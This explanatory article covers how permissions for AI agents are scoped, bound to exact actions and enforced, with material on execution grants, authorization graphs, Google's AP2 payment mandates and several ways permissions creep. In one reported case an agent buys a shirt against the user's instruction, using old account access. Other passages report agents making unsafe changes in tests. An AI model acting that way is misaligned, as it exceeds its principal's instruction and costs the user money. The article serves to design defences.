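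Spending caps can fail if they apply to each recipient separately. If a company lets an agent pay three suppliers up to $500 a month each, adding a fourth raises the possible total from $1,500 to $2,000, even though the $500 cap hasn't changed. Dakota, a payments provider, therefore won't let customers add a payee to an agent's permission unless the permission also limits the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Customers can always remove payees, since this can only reduce what the agent may spend.

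### From approval to execution

A user can approve one action and get a slightly different one. The agent may change a detail after the user answers, or the files may change before the agent acts. To prevent this, the harness can tie the approval to one exact action:

1. The agent prepares the complete action, such as deleting twelve named files, and leaves no details to fill in later.
2. The harness shows the user that action and its known effects. It doesn't rely on the agent's description.
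3. If the user approves, the harness records the decision with a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents.
4. Just before the deletion, the harness calculates the fingerprints again and stops if any of them has changed.
5. The harness carries out the action once and marks the approval as used.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the security company Havenlon, describes software that checks the final action rather than the user's original request or the agent's plan, because the amount or recipient may have changed along the way. If the action satisfies every rule, the software can issue an execution grant, which permits that one action. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence can't satisfy a rule. An organization can add conditions to its basic policy for a particular kind of work, but can't use them to weaken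 the policy.

The software checks the conditions again when the agent tries to use the grant. Nobody can reactivate a grant after it has been used, withdrawn or allowed to expire. Wu and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. Limiting each grant to one use would prevent the duplicate payments that can follow a lost connection.

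The test used a small demonstration program, not a bank's systems. The grant protects the money only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An agent that knows the user's banking password could log in and make the transfer.

Recording approvals as structured data can also make violations easier to detect. In the insurance scheme that Hua and colleagues designed, an approval to send an email covers one call with a specific recipient and message, so it doesn't cover a changed message or a second email. Their software searched agents' logs for broken rules and detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the harness also recorded authorizations and other relevant information as structured data.

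Some of the false alarms came from permissions that users had given only in conversation, which the software couldn't check. In one task, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address. The software flagged the email because the address wasn't on its list of approved recipients, even though the user had clearly given permission.

### What if something changes after the user approves?

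If the user edits one of twelve files after approving their deletion, the harness should keep that file. It isn't obvious what should happen to the other eleven. Asking about all twelve again is safe but wastes the user's attention. Deleting the eleven is reasonable if the approvals don't depend on each other, but not if the edited file was supposed to replace them.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the harness keep a graph of linked records showing what the user has permitted, what the agent has verified, and what follows from both. Each record has a version number. When a record changes, the harness cancels only the records that depend on it.

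In the paper's example, an agent is booking flights for two passengers, and the user changes the travel date for passenger B. This cancels the choice of flight for B but leaves the permission for passenger A in place. If B's new flight costs more than the user's limit, the agent asks the user only to raise the limit for B. Before booking, the harness checks that every record it relied on still has the same version number, and then uses up the permission.

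The graph also separates facts from permission. If a user has set a limit of $100 and the airline quotes $120, the agent knows the correct price but may not pay it. A user's answer to a factual question can also give the agent information without permission. If the agent asks whether "old-phone.zip" has a backup and the user says yes, deletion is less risky, but the user may still want to keep the archive. Perhaps they thought the agent was checking that the backup worked. The agent has to ask separately whether it may delete the file.

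Permission for an action may not cover all its consequences either. Wang and colleagues describe a traveler who pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate and can't get the remaining $152 back. The traveler approved the flight and the use of the certificate, but might have paid by card if they had known about the loss. So the harness also requires the traveler's approval for the loss itself.

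The researchers tested the system on 164 airline and retail tasks with each of three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without extra checks, the agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs. Each of three existing safety systems reduced that number to between 41 and 45, and the graph reduced it to 8. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before in five of the six combinations of model and task type, so they didn't become safer just by refusing to act.

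In a second test, which used fixed cases and answers, the facts or the user's permissions changed after the agent proposed an action. The harness could get only a limited number of missing facts or approvals.

| What the harness did after a change | Safely completed, up to 4 answers | Safely completed, up to 16 answers | Unsafe cases, up to 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused the old approval | 25.0% | 25.0% | 702 |
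| Started again from nothing | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| Approved actions but not their separate consequences | 58.3% | 62.5% | 351 |
| Used the full graph | 91.7% | 100.0% | 0 |

Reusing old approvals was by far the most dangerous policy, and only about one in seven actions it allowed was safe. Starting again was safe but used up the available answers on questions the user had already settled. The researchers designed these cases to test the mechanism, so the 702 unsafe cases don't indicate how often approvals become outdated in ordinary use.

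The results also depend on rules that a developer has to write for each tool. If nobody records that a certificate loses its remaining value, the harness won't prompt the user about it. Another AI model played the users in the airline and retail tasks, so the results don't account for people who get bored or approve things without reading them.

### Standing permission to spend money

Limited permissions are most developed for payments, where the amount and the payee are easy to write down. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records, so a shop or bank can check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has altered it. The first version had an Intent Mandate, which stated the conditions for a purchase, and a Cart Mandate, which approved a particular purchase.

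AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, reorganizes these records so that a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate is a broad authorization that sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, while a closed mandate approves one exact purchase.

If the user is present at the time of purchase, they see the final purchase and approve the closed mandates themselves. If they will be absent then, the agent must first show them its interpretation of their request. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The user confirms this, perhaps with a fingerprint, on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model. The agent can later sign the closed mandates itself, but it must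 send the user's open mandates with them. The shop checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the company that holds the card details checks the payment.

A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent spend up to $200 at one named shop within an hour. A mandate can also allow repeated payments, such as one a month for a year. With a limit of $100 per payment, the agent could spend $1,200 in total, so the user can add an overall budget of, say, $1,000. Someone then has to keep a running total, because a shop can't tell from one order how much the agent has already spent.

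Some conditions are harder to check. In another of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can compare prices, but it can't check "close to the main stage" until the phrase is turned into a list of seats or sections. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

Since 2019, EU law has required something similar to a closed mandate for many online payments. Under the technical standards for the second Payment Services Directive, the payer has to see the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment works only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, one code covers the total amount and the specified payees.

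An open mandate fits this rule less well, because the user may approve it before anyone knows the final price or even the shop. AP2's sample names the shop but leaves the amount open. The EU standards exempt some payments, including certain small ones and those to payees the user has listed as trusted. For other payments, an agent may have to go back to the user for approval of the exact purchase.

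### Can an old permission override today's instruction?

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. It can do so because the user gave the agent's software access to their shop account through OAuth weeks earlier, and that permission still allows purchases. The shop accepts the order because the permission is valid. It never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that provides the agent.

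This problem comes from standing access to an account, not from AP2's mandates. Luitel says AP2 meets some of the requirements for solving it, since its mandates carry the user's limits to the shop and the payment companies. But a similar conflict could arise under AP2. If the user signs an open mandate for shoes on Monday and says "don't buy anything today" on Tuesday, the shop still sees only Monday's mandate. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which would leave less time for such conflicts but not rule them out.

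Luitel's remedy is a signed record for each task. For the shirt, it would allow 15 minutes of searching, prohibit purchases, and bar the agent from passing the ability to buy to another agent. The user would approve the record before the agent started. At checkout, the shop would read the record and refuse the order, even though the agent still had access to the account. This would work only if shops agreed to check the records, and they have little reason to turn away paying customers unless they bear the cost of disputed orders.

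Some of this work has started. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see information about what the consumer authorized. US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service.

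People are already letting agents shop. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, purchases through its Muse averaged more than $200. In July, Lumar's *AP2* still listed the protocol as in early pilots, so most of these purchases probably relied on ordinary account access and saved cards.

### How a permission grows

The shirt purchase is a case of scope creep, because the user gave permission for earlier purchases and the agent used it during a search. Agents can exceed a permission's original purpose in at least four ways, even if nobody intends it.

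"Always allow" rules are often broader than the action that prompted them. A user who is tired of approving one test script may allow every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. The harness should offer the narrowest rule that would have covered the approved action and cancel that rule when the task ends. Claude Code's auto mode already suspends some of the broadest rules. If a user wants to keep a rule longer, the harness could periodically show them what the agent has done under it.

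A reused credential keeps its old access when the agent starts a new task, so a login that a user shared for finding an invoice may still allow deletions a month later. The best protection is to give each task its own short-lived credential, limited to what that task needs. AP2 also puts the agent's public key in each open mandate, so another program that copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key.

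Instructions can also disappear during a long session. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may replace the early part of a conversation with a summary. If the user said "never delete archives with photos in them" in the morning and the summary omits it, the agent will no longer have that instruction in the afternoon. The harness should store limits outside the conversation and enforce them itself.

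Wang and colleagues' results give this some support. Agents made unsafe changes in 14 of 150 airline runs when the harness cleared its record of permissions between actions, and in 6 when it kept the record. These counts are small, and the test cleared the record without shortening the conversation, so a bad summary could have a larger or smaller effect.

Delegation can increase the total number of actions a permission allows. If an agent may delete 80 files and gives a copy of that permission to each of three helpers, the helpers could delete 240 files without any of them exceeding its limit. Setting a separate budget for each payee creates the same problem. The harness can prevent this by keeping one count for all the agents or by dividing the allowance, for example by letting each helper delete 25 files.

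The user may also not want the agent to delegate at all. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets a legal agent delegate authority only with express permission, and a similar default would make sense for irreversible actions by AI agents. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents. Luitel would require any authority that one agent passes to another to stay within the original limits and carry the same reference number, so that investigators could trace it to the user's request.

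### Commands with hidden effects and limits nobody understood

The exact text of a command doesn't always show what the command will do. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their system can require a user to approve the exact text of a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) but can't check its effects. For example, a command to delete every zip file older than a year doesn't name any files. The computer works out the list when the command runs, so it may delete a file that passed the age limit after the user gave approval.

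For simple commands, the harness can list the files to be deleted, get approval for them, and then delete them by name. It can't do this for a script that selects files to delete as it runs. If the harness can't determine a script's effects in advance, it should run the script on a staged copy of the files or refuse to run it under a broad authorization.

A signature doesn't show that the user understood the limits. Under AP2, the shopping agent writes the mandate, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent determines what the user wants. Suppose the agent interprets "close to the main stage" as Section C, which is actually beside a smaller stage. It repeats "two tickets in Section C" to the user, who has never seen a map of the venue, and the user approves. The agent then buys exactly what the mandate allows. Wu and colleagues note the same limitation in their proposal, which can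 show that an action matches the recorded intention but not that the record is correct.

Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words alongside the structured limits, so that investigators can compare the two. This would expose the mistake about Section C. It wouldn't help if the user's own words were wrong, for example if they asked for Friday tickets but meant Saturday.

A signed mandate could leave the user worse off in a dispute. The shop can show that it checked the limits, and the payment company can show that the user approved the mandate, but the user still has nonrefundable tickets beside the wrong stage. AP2 provides evidence for such disputes but doesn't decide who bears the loss. If payment companies treat a signed mandate as proof that the user wanted the purchase, users will pay for the agent's misreadings as well as their own mistakes.
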